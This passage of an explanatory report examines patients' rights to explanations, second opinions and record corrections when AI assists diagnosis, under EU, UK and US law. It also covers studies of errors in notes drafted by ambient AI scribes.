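Ploug and Holm don't want hospitals to send all of this to every patient, because most will be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. In their account, the only duty in every case is to tell the patient that the clinician used advice from AI. The hospital must be able to supply the rest if a patient contests the result, and it must train staff to help patients judge whether they have good grounds.

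### Which of the thirteen would help

The tenth item would help Daniel most, because the hospital would reconsider if the mole had grown, and it has. The first would also help, because he would learn that the software had no information about the growth. He can use both without understanding machine learning. The eleventh and twelfth would help too, because he would learn that no specialist has examined the mole itself.

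Daniel can use the accuracy figures to estimate how often a benign rating is wrong. If 50 of every 1,000 moles photographed are melanomas, the software misses 5 of them and clears 760 of the 950 harmless moles, so 5 of its 765 benign ratings are wrong, or about 1 in 150. But Daniel has dark skin. If the software caught only 70% of melanomas on dark skin, about 1 in 50 benign ratings for dark-skinned patients would be wrong, assuming the same share of their moles are melanomas. The hospital can't tell him which figure applies, because nobody tested the software's accuracy separately by skin colour.

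That gap gives him an argument, though it doesn't show that his rating is wrong. Ploug and Holm say that if the general information reveals a plausible bias, the patient should be able to have it investigated in his own case. Staff might alter the input to see whether the result changes, or compare the software's answer with a doctor's. For a mole on the calf, the simplest check is to have a dermatologist look at it.

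Other items would be much less useful to Daniel. He can't do much with the names of the hospitals that labelled the training photographs, though an expert who suspected poor labelling could. Most of the information about bias and performance would probably do more good if the hospital read it before buying the software.

A hospital could answer the questions about data and the division of labour from its own records, if it keeps them. It would depend on the manufacturer for training data and test results, so it should secure access to them in the purchase contract. A clinician could set the conditions for reconsideration. Responsibility is harder to state in advance, because the hospital, the dermatologist and the manufacturer may each blame the others after a patient is harmed.

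The key indicators are the hardest to supply accurately. Ploug and Holm argue that their requirements don't force developers to choose less accurate models, because nobody has to follow every calculation. That seems right for twelve of the items. But Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that a heat map shows which parts of an image the software weighted most, not what information it took from them, and that explanations constructed afterwards may sound plausible without matching the model's internal logic. The hospital might tell Daniel that the software relied on an even colour and a regular border when it had relied on something else in the photograph, and he would then contest the wrong reasons.

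### Limits set by patients' understanding

Even accurate answers may be hard for patients to use. Ankolekar cites a finding that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using the health information they need. Many highly educated people also struggle with medical statistics. Adding technical detail can overload patients, who then defer to the doctor.

Ankolekar suggests a shorter explanation that covers what the system recommends and for which decision, its confidence level and what that means in practice, its important limitations, and the alternatives. She would judge the explanation by whether patients can answer questions about these points afterwards. For Daniel, the test might be whether he can say what would make the hospital reconsider. Asking him this is a better test than checking whether he signed a form, but it takes staff time that clinics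 may not have.

Some patients can't contest a decision themselves. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* gives the examples of unconscious patients, people with delirium or cognitive impairment, and children. Someone else must object for them, and relatives, clinicians and institutions may disagree about what to do. The paper also warns that patients with poor digital skills will find the same formal rights harder to use. A right that depends on reading thirteen answers on a website will mostly help patients who are already good at getting what they need from hospitals.

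### Whether this asks more of AI than of doctors

One could object that this requires more of AI than of doctors, since nobody tells Daniel how many melanomas his dermatologist misses or how much dark skin she saw in training. Ploug and Holm agree that doctors can also be biased or wrong, and say that patients need a set of requirements for doctors too. Those requirements would have to be different, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's "training data". But Ploug and Holm leave that list for others to write, so at present their account does require more of AI.

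Some of the difference is defensible. A manufacturer can test its software on thousands of photographs and give every hospital the same figures, while one dermatologist may see too few melanomas to produce a reliable miss rate. A flaw in the software can also affect patients in every hospital that uses it. But neither reason justifies telling Daniel that software rated his photograph while not telling him if a trainee did.

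### The argument for a right to a second opinion

Information helps Daniel object, but he also needs someone to reassess his case. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) argues that patients should have a right to an independent assessment when AI has contributed to their diagnosis or treatment plan. The health service would have a duty to provide this assessment, not just to let patients arrange their own.

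Ploug and Holm argue that patients should have a right to a second opinion, because people have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm. No AI system will be perfectly accurate and unbiased, so some patients will be harmed. Informed consent and a right to refuse AI offer weaker protection, because a patient who refuses loses the benefits of AI and does nothing to correct the error. A second opinion lets patients keep those benefits and challenge the mistake, and Ploug and Holm see no compelling reason against it.

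Doctors also make mistakes, so this argument by itself would support a right to a second opinion on any diagnosis. Ploug and Holm give several reasons for singling out AI. Doctors can discuss their reasons with a patient and adapt the explanation to his situation, which AI systems can't yet do with the same sensitivity. Automation bias and loss of skill may also keep doctors from checking the AI's output independently. And a fixed model gives the same answer for the same data, so Daniel would gain nothing by having the hospital run his photograph through the software again, whereas a doctor who reconsiders a case may notice her mistake.

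The contrast about reasons fits poorly with their 2020 paper. There they described doctors as arguably "black boxes" too, since nobody can fully reproduce a doctor's reasoning, and found no relevant difference between AI and doctors that would justify double standards. In the later paper, they say that a doctor's diagnostic reasoning can be replicated step by step. The earlier description is more plausible for a dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance. The point about repeated errors is stronger, although it fits image software better than language models, which may give different answers when asked the same question twice.

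Ploug and Holm would accept a second opinion from a separate AI system instead of a human if the system were sufficiently independent, though they leave open what independence requires. Two products trained on similar photographs of light-skinned patients might both be wrong about Daniel. Ploug and Holm also argue that patients should be able to choose a fully automated diagnosis if it is likely to produce a better outcome, even if no doctor can explain it.

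### Cost, delay and the same tool

If all 765 people with a benign rating in the earlier example asked to see a dermatologist, the service would need 765 appointments to find at most five melanomas. That would remove much of the benefit of using the software. Offering appointments only to people who can give a reason, such as a mole that has grown, would be much cheaper. But patients who can't explain their worry, including some with melanoma, would not get an appointment. Ploug and Holm say that services should set criteria based on how important the decision is and how likely the system is to be wrong, but they leave the details of funding to others. This weakens their claim that there is no compelling reason against the right, since cost is the most likely reason a health service would give.

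Second opinions currently suit non-urgent care because another doctor needs time to read the notes, examine the patient and perhaps order tests. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that automation bias is more likely under time pressure, so emergency patients may be the ones who most need a second opinion and are least likely to get one. A second AI system could answer in seconds, but if it disagreed with the first, somebody would still have to decide what to do.

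The second clinician may also see the earlier "benign" result in Daniel's file or use the same software. Ploug and Holm define a second opinion as one that the treating team's views have not influenced, so hers might not count as one. Daniel could reduce this risk by asking her to examine the mole before she reads the earlier report and asking which software she uses. Ploug and Holm also accept that independent opinions from doctors may become harder to get as reliance on AI grows.

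A second opinion can also be wrong. If software becomes more accurate than dermatologists, a dermatologist who disagrees with it will often be mistaken. Daniel can settle the matter with a biopsy, which can show whether the mole is a melanoma. A patient who disputes a diagnosis of depression has no equivalent test, so another opinion may leave him with two answers and no clear reason to prefer either. The case for a right to a second opinion is therefore strongest when further tests can resolve the disagreement at a reasonable cost.

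### What Article 22 of the GDPR provides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

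If the hospital in Daniel's case had sent the software's rating straight to him with his explicit consent, he could use all three rights, though none guarantees a different answer. Human intervention would mean having his case reviewed by someone competent to judge the mole and with the power to change the result. He could express his view by telling the reviewer that the mole had grown. He could contest the decision by asking the hospital to reconsider whether "benign" was right.

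The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data. Such decisions generally need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, consent protects patients less than it might seem to, because they depend on their doctors and often have no other way to get good care. The GDPR also doesn't require hospitals to offer an alternative without AI.

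Where Article 22 applies, the patient can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must give the person an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. Such an explanation would give Daniel some of Ploug and Holm's thirteen items, but only if he could show that the decision was solely automated.

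### Why "solely" leaves out most medical advice

A dermatologist approved Daniel's result, so the hospital would say that she made the decision and that Article 22 doesn't apply. Most clinical AI falls outside the Article for this reason. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight intended to protect patients can also weaken their claim to an explanation.

But a signature alone shouldn't be enough to avoid Article 22. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators, says that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the competence and authority to change the decision. Daniel could argue that a dermatologist who approves forty ratings in a morning doesn't meaningfully review any of them. This would be hard for him to prove, because the hospital has the records of how long she spent and how often she disagrees with the software.

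The Court of Justice may have made such arguments easier in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, supplied a score to a bank, which then decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated "decision" under Article 22, even though the bank took the final step, because the bank relied on the score so strongly that a low one led to refusal in almost all cases.

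Daniel could similarly argue that if dermatologists almost always accept the software's rating, the rating may be the real decision and their approval a formality. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* considers such a broad interpretation possible for medical AI, but concludes that courts will probably have to look at the clinician's role case by case. The analogy is also limited because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the bank did not claim to have independently calculated the applicant's chance of repaying.

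A high rate of agreement with the software should not be enough to prove Daniel's point. If the software is right 95% of the time, a careful dermatologist who examines every mole herself will agree with it about 95% of the time. What Daniel's dermatologist does when the software is wrong would be more informative. If the hospital had planted wrong ratings as a test and she approved nearly all of them, Daniel would have strong evidence that her review was not meaningful. But few patients could get such evidence unless a court or regulator ordered the hospital to produce it.

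### Whether the EU has amended Article 22

Article 22 has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would have rewritten the right as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

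National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, appeared to drop the change to the Article's structure in their first draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi welcomed this. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, described Article 22 as a right but kept the clarification about contracts. If that clarification became law, it would probably matter more to banks than to hospitals, because decisions based on health data must also meet the stricter conditions.

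The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The AI Act part of the package is already law. Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates its adoption to 29 June 2026.

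### Explanations under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids the problem with "solely" because it covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. A person can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

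But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as software for emergency triage or for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. Daniel's mole software, like most diagnostic AI, counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 doesn't give him a right to an explanation. He could ask for one if software in an emergency department had ranked him as a low priority and a nurse had made him wait six hours.

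Ankolekar writes that the Act gives patients a legal basis to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, and expects many medical systems to count as high-risk. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, however, says that Article 86 explicitly excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. This narrower reading is closer to the text, although Article 86 doesn't mention medical devices and leaves most of them out only because it is limited to systems listed in Annex III. Emergency triage software that is also a medical device should still be covered, because Annex III lists it.

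The gap is hard to justify from a patient's point of view. Wrongly classifying a skin lesion as benign can do as much harm as assigning the wrong triage category, and patients usually have more time to use an explanation after a skin check than in an emergency. Even where Article 86 applies, it gives patients an explanation, not a new decision.

Patients may also have to wait to use Article 86, because the main duties for Annex III systems now begin in December 2027. Article 86 arguably applies sooner, since it is in a different chapter of the Act, but a patient would struggle to rely on it before the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

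### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The new articles loosen the restrictions on many solely automated decisions, but those that use health data still need either explicit consent or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest.

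The new text defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". When such a decision has significant effects, the organisation must tell the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. If Daniel lived in Manchester, he would face much the same difficulty as in the EU. He could argue that the dermatologist's approval wasn't meaningful, and the Act's wording supports that argument more directly than the word "solely" does. But if she had looked carefully at the photograph and agreed with the software, these safeguards wouldn't apply, even if both were wrong.

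### Second opinions, refusals and complaints

England has no appeal procedure specifically for a diagnosis that AI suggested and a clinician approved. The EU has no general one either, although individual countries' health laws may offer more. Patients therefore have to use routes that existed before AI. The advantage is that they don't need to prove that software caused the mistake, or even know that the hospital used any.

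The quickest way to contest a diagnosis is to return to the clinician with new information. Daniel can tell his family doctor that the mole has grown and ask for a dermatologist to examine it in person. If the hospital refuses, he can ask for a second opinion. NHS patients have no legal right to one, but doctors rarely refuse to arrange one. He should also ask for his photograph to go with the referral, since the only finding in the original report is "benign".

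An adult with the capacity to decide can refuse an operation that software recommended, for any reason. But Daniel has nothing to refuse, because the hospital has offered him no treatment. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* notes that the right to physical integrity lets patients reject automated procedures but doesn't give them access to a non-AI alternative. If every dermatology service in the area uses the software, Daniel may have to choose between accepting it and travelling elsewhere.

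If nobody will look again, Daniel can complain to the hospital, normally within 12 months. A complaint can produce an explanation, an apology or a new appointment, and he could use Ploug and Holm's items as a list of questions to include. If he isn't satisfied with the hospital's answer, he can go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS in England independently and for free. The ombudsman can find that the care fell short and recommend that the hospital put things right, but it doesn't provide a new diagnosis. Because an investigation can take far longer than a patient with a possible melanoma should wait, he should pursue the second opinion at the same time.

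He can also ask for a copy of his personal data, which should include the photograph and the rating, and complain to the data protection regulator if the hospital refuses. The records may help him show what went wrong, but the regulator won't reassess the mole. Correcting his medical record and claiming compensation are separate processes with different rules.

### Martha's Rule

Hospital inpatients in England have a faster route if their condition is getting worse. Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff can request an urgent review at any time of day from a different team, usually one that specialises in critical care. Staff should also regularly ask patients how they are feeling and whether they think they are getting better or worse. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after hospital staff failed to act on her family's concerns. NHS England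 has extended the scheme to all acute hospitals in the country.

Martha's Rule could catch some AI errors, although it was not designed for AI. Suppose software rates an inpatient's risk of sepsis as low and the ward team decides to wait. If her sister notices that she has become confused, the sister can call the review team without knowing about the software or explaining why its score might be wrong. She can call even if the patient is too ill to object. This makes Martha's Rule much easier to use than a right that begins with a request for information.

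The review team should examine the patient before looking at the software's score, for the same reasons that Daniel's second dermatologist should. Martha's Rule covers only hospital patients whose condition may be deteriorating, so it would not help Daniel, who feels well and is waiting at home for a dermatology appointment.

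## Checking and correcting AI-generated medical records

A patient who contests a diagnosis, or an insurer's refusal to pay, usually has to argue from her medical record. If an ambient scribe drafted that record, the main safeguard against the scribe's mistakes is the clinician who reads the draft and signs it. Researchers have counted the errors in drafts and measured how much clinicians edit them, but they know much less about how many errors remain after clinicians sign.

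### From conversation to signed note

Speech recognition turns the scribe's recording of the conversation into a transcript. A language model selects what seems clinically relevant and arranges it under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician edits this draft and signs it, which makes it part of the patient's record. Colleagues then copy from the signed note into later notes and referral letters, and billing staff use it to justify charges.

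Errors can enter at every step. The recording contains only what people say aloud, so if a doctor feels a lump in a patient's abdomen and doesn't mention it, the scribe can't include it in the note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes such omissions from recorded content that the model dropped. A better model might reduce only the second kind.

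Speech recognition adds misheard words to the record. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language cardiology clinic where the AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a report that the patient was having no fun. A doctor would notice either of these at once, but a wrong dose is much easier to miss. The software can also attribute words to the wrong person. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians in California, who described drafts that listed a spouse's transplant as the patient's own, or included a chemotherapy order for someone else because a nurse had come in to discuss it.

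The language model can make mistakes even with a perfect transcript. It may leave out a diagnosis that the doctor stated, or record an ECG as done when someone still has to book it. One clinician interviewed by Guo and colleagues said that asking a patient about black stools was enough to make "black stool" appear in the draft. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that some notes of telephone consultations included physical examinations.

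Once a clinician has signed an AI-drafted note, other people may repeat its errors. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) gives the example of a draft that leaves out a patient's breathlessness, so the next clinician doesn't know she mentioned it. Clinicians were already spreading errors by copying and pasting old notes. AI scribes introduce more errors to copy, and other AI tools may now include them in summaries.

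### How often drafts are wrong

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 participating doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts, usually later the same day. They found that 18% of the checked drafts omitted something they would have included, 11.5% contained something the software had made up, and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something people had actually said.

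The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 drafts (5.3%) they found at least one potentially serious error, such as an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. The doctors were volunteers who judged their own visits from memory, so they may not have noticed when a draft left out something they had also forgotten.

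In an August 2026 preprint, Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. The scribes wrote 565 notes, which could be checked against transcripts. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each important suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes, or 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which access to a patient's record might have prevented. In one note, the scribe halved a paracetamol dose. In another, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

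These rates depend heavily on the standard that reviewers apply. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, the same model accepted 79.0% of candidate errors, up from 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled contained an error. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the candidates and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 of those the model had accepted. But they also judged all the rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors, so 31.3% may be too low, unless clinicians tend to agree with whatever is flagged.

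Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found that 1.47% contained invented content. If errors fell at random, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. Real errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the share lower. A hospital choosing between two AI scribes should therefore test both in the same way rather than compare the rates their makers publish.

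### How the drafts compare with human notes

Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington presented a comparison of AI and human notes at the American College of Physicians' meeting in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the researchers gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

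The human notes scored higher than the AI notes for every visit. Federal Practitioner reports that the largest gap was for a visit about low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted press coverage of the study, reports that the other gaps were between three and eight points, and that two of them were not statistically significant.

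The recordings were demanding. Two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The clinicians wrote their notes outside a working clinic, with no patients waiting. Ordinary human notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The result was unfavorable to the vendor's own product, despite the vendor's interest in the comparison.

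The bigger limitation for patients is that the Washington study compared finished human notes with unedited drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who led an earlier test of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on the edited note that goes into the chart.

### What clinicians change before they sign

Doctors in the Davis pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts untouched, based on the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply figures. One doctor changed 1.9% of words on average and another 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found that 28 clinicians rewrote their drafts heavily, while four accepted them almost unchanged.

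If unedited drafts were as likely as edited ones to contain a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes in the Davis pilot would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The real number is probably lower, because doctors are more likely to leave a good draft alone. But serious errors may also have survived in notes that doctors edited.

The share of words changed is a poor measure of how well someone reviewed a note. In a 400-word note, correcting "leg weakness" to "no leg weakness" adds one word, or about 0.25% of the text. A doctor who rewrites a third of the note in her preferred style could still miss that error.

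*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes and classified 713 edits. Tests and procedures featured in 40% of the edits and medications in 27%, while only 7% replaced everyday words with medical terms or the reverse. Clinicians were therefore doing more than rewording the notes. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and nobody checked whether the final versions were correct.

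Edits don't necessarily improve a note. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviews patients itself, unlike an ambient scribe, and drafts a note for a doctor to approve. The doctors often edited these notes, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch at this stage. A doctor may notice an invented symptom when she reads the draft, but nothing on the screen reminds her of a missing one. If she signs twenty notes at the end of the day, she has to remember twenty conversations. Reading each draft right after the visit would help, and so would reading it with the patient. Good Morning America describes a Pennsylvania doctor who showed the AI summary to a patient before she left. This takes little time and adds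 a reviewer who heard the whole conversation.

Guo and colleagues suggest that clinicians follow a fixed routine for checking the riskiest details, such as drug names and doses, tests, the patient's identity and how certain a diagnosis is. This is more useful than telling them to "review the draft", but it takes time, and clinics use AI scribes largely to save time. The cardiology clinic in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* measured about 30% less documentation time per visit. It is unclear how much of such a saving would remain if clinicians checked every note thoroughly.

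### What the rules require of the person who signs

Review of an AI-drafted note takes place when it is signed. As noted in Anna's case, NHS England expects whoever uses the scribe to check the note. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, requires them to keep clear and accurate records, however they produce them.

Texas Senate Bill 1188, which requires practitioners to tell patients about diagnostic AI, also requires those who use such AI to review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. According to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, violations can lead to financial penalties, and repeat offenders can lose their licences.

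The law may not cover every scribe, though. The bill as introduced in the Texas Legislature applied to AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to check that the information was accurate before entering it in the record. The final version applies only to diagnostic purposes and leaves the manner of review to the Board's standards. A scribe that only summarises a conversation is arguably not covered, while one that suggests a diagnosis or treatment probably is. The scribes that Guo and colleagues studied draft an assessment and plan as well as a history, so a cautious clinic would assume the duty applies to them.

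None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires the clinician to compare the draft with the recording. The signature on a record does not show how carefully the doctor read the draft.

### Errors that patients find

Patients who read their notes often find mistakes, but the best evidence predates AI scribes. In 2017, Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health systems. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% reported a mistake and 9% reported one they considered serious. Only about a fifth of the patients invited to the survey responded, and people who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond.

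The survey didn't check whether the patients were right. In an earlier project in Boston, also before AI scribes, clinicians reviewed concerns that patients had raised about their notes and judged 64% of them to be definite or possible safety concerns. This suggests that patients can be useful reviewers, although the figure comes from a small number of reports.

The evidence on AI-drafted notes is still mostly anecdotal. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) describes a physician assistant who posted this request to fellow clinicians after being a patient, but one post can't show how common the problem is. A new survey would need to record which notes an AI scribe had drafted. It should also count errors per note. The 21% is a share of patients, each of whom may have read several notes in a year, so it can't be compared directly with the rates for drafts.

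### Amending a record under HIPAA

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives patients the right to request corrections to their medical records (45 CFR 164.526). The rule applies to insurers and to most doctors and hospitals.

The patient sends an amendment request to the organisation that holds the record. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the organisation may require the request to be in writing and give a reason, as long as it tells patients this in advance. It then has 60 days to act. It can extend this deadline once by up to 30 days if it writes to the patient within the first 60 days to explain the delay and give a completion date.

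The organisation can refuse on four grounds, which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces:

- it did not create the information, unless the patient gives a reasonable basis to believe that whoever did is no longer available to amend it;
- the information is not in the "designated record set", which mainly means medical and billing records and others used to make decisions about patients;
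- the patient has no right to inspect the information;
- the information is accurate and complete.

If an organisation refuses to correct a record, it must explain why in writing. The patient can respond with a statement of disagreement, and the organisation can add a rebuttal. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the organisation to include her statement, or an accurate summary of it, whenever it later discloses the disputed information. If she doesn't submit a statement, she can ask the organisation to include her original request and its refusal instead. She can also complain to the US Department of Health and Human Services.

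If the organisation accepts the request, it must identify the affected records and attach the amendment or link to it. It doesn't have to delete the original text. This may frustrate patients, but a later doctor may need to know what a colleague believed when prescribing a drug. The organisation must also make reasonable efforts to inform anyone the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient. Another hospital or insurer covered by HIPAA that receives such a notice must amend its own copy.

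### Rectification under the GDPR

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. The UK has kept the same right. These rules differ from HIPAA mainly in their deadlines and in who must be told about the correction.

| | HIPAA amendment | GDPR rectification |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 60 days, with one extension of up to 30 | One month, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests |
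| Main grounds for refusal | The four listed above | The data are accurate and complete, or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive |
| After a refusal | Statement of disagreement, or a complaint to the health department | Complaint to the data protection regulator, or court action |
| Telling others | Reasonable efforts to tell people the patient names and those who might rely on the error to her detriment | Tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

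A patient in Europe can also ask the organisation to restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks them. HIPAA's amendment rule has no equivalent. But HIPAA gives a patient whose amendment request is denied a clearer right to have a statement of disagreement accompany the record. The GDPR mentions a supplementary statement only as a way to complete incomplete data.

### Wrong facts and disputed opinions

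A recording can show whether a patient told her doctor that she smokes, because that is a question of fact. The statement that her pain is "probably due to anxiety" is a clinical opinion, and even if it is wrong, the note is still an accurate record of what the doctor thought. Both systems therefore let an organisation keep an opinion that the patient disputes. The UK's data protection regulator considers that a diagnosis later proved wrong can stay in the record, as long as the record makes the later findings clear. A patient who wants a different diagnosis needs a second opinion rather than a rectification request.

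AI scribes blur this distinction because they can misreport a doctor's opinion. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that the scribe records a diagnosis as definite when the clinician says "possibly". In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam candidate's script, the EU's Court of Justice said that an examiner's comments could be inaccurate if they didn't correctly record the examiner's own assessment. By the same reasoning, a patient could seek rectification of "fibromyalgia" if the doctor had said "possibly fibromyalgia". The clinic might reply that the doctor adopted the stronger wording by signing the note. The patient should therefore ask the doctor whether the note reflects the doctor's opinion at the time, which is easier to answer than whether the diagnosis is right.

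### One false symptom in three records

Grace, an invented patient in the United States, is 58 and has had back pain for three weeks. Her doctor asks if her left leg feels weak, and she says no. The AI scribe turns the question into a symptom and writes "reports weakness in left leg". The doctor signs the note without noticing the error. He refers Grace to a spine surgeon, and his staff copy the line into the referral and into a request for her insurer to cover an MRI. Suppose the insurer covers scans for back pain only after six weeks unless the patient has a sign of nerve damage. It approves the request because of the reported weakness.

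A week later, Grace reads the note online and sends the clinic a request to amend it. She tells the clinic that the surgeon and the insurer received the error.

| Where the error is | What needs correcting |
|---|---|
| The clinic's note | A dated amendment stating that Grace denied weakness, and a correction to any problem list or billing code based on it |
| The referral | A corrected letter to the surgeon, who should reconsider how urgent the appointment is and amend any note that repeats the symptom |
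| The insurance request | Corrected information for the insurer, which may reconsider its approval if the scan hasn't happened yet |

Correcting only the clinic's note would leave the other two errors in place. Grace could ask the surgeon and the insurer for corrections directly, but they might refuse because they didn't create the information, so it makes sense to start with the clinic. If the surgeon has written a new note that repeats the false symptom, she may need to send him a separate request.

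The error has helped Grace so far by getting her a quicker scan, but it could hurt her later if it stays in her record. If her leg really does become weak in six months, that could be a sign of a new and urgent problem, but a doctor who reads the old note may assume she has had the weakness all along. The note may also make the surgeon more likely to recommend an operation. The clinic also can't ignore the false information it gave the insurer, even if the doctor still thinks she needs the scan. He would have to justify the scan using her real symptoms, and if the insurer then refused, she could appeal.

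### If the clinic has deleted the audio

If the clinic still has the recording, somebody can settle the matter in a few minutes by listening to the doctor's question and Grace's answer. A transcript is weaker evidence because it may contain the same mistake as the note. For example, speech recognition could have missed a quiet "no", and the transcript would then seem to confirm the note.

If the clinic has deleted the recording, Grace still has the right to request an amendment, but her point will be harder to prove. The clinic would have to rely on her account, the doctor's memory and the rest of the note. A recorded test showing normal leg strength would support her. A saved copy of the AI draft would show whether the scribe or the doctor introduced the symptom, but not what Grace said. If the doctor remembers nothing and trusts his signed note, the clinic may refuse the request because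 it considers the record accurate. Grace's remaining option would then be to submit a statement of disagreement.

Grace would have one more argument in Europe. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that the personal data they hold are accurate, so a clinic that deleted the only direct evidence shouldn't simply demand that the patient prove the error. But it also says organisations should keep personal data no longer than necessary, which is a reason to delete recordings early. HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records, so in the United States how long a clinic keeps recordings depends on state law, the clinic's policy and its contract with the vendor.

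A clinic could keep recordings for 30 days after the note becomes available to the patient, and suspend deletion if she disputes anything in it. Grace read her note after a week, so her recording would still have been available. Deleting the audio as soon as the doctor signs the note removes the best evidence before the patient has seen the note. Keeping every recording for years would be hard to justify, because patients talk to doctors about abortions, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and a leaked recording would be worse than a leaked summary.

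## Human review of insurance denials

Suppose Grace's clinic corrects its note and tells the insurer that her leg isn't weak. Her doctor still wants the MRI because Grace had breast cancer nine years ago and back pain can be a sign that cancer has spread to the spine, so he sends a new request. In the United States, a growing number of laws require that a person make any decision to refuse such a request on medical grounds. Few rules for AI in diagnosis are as direct. But these laws don't protect every patient, and they differ in how much work they require of that person.

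### How a request moves through an insurer

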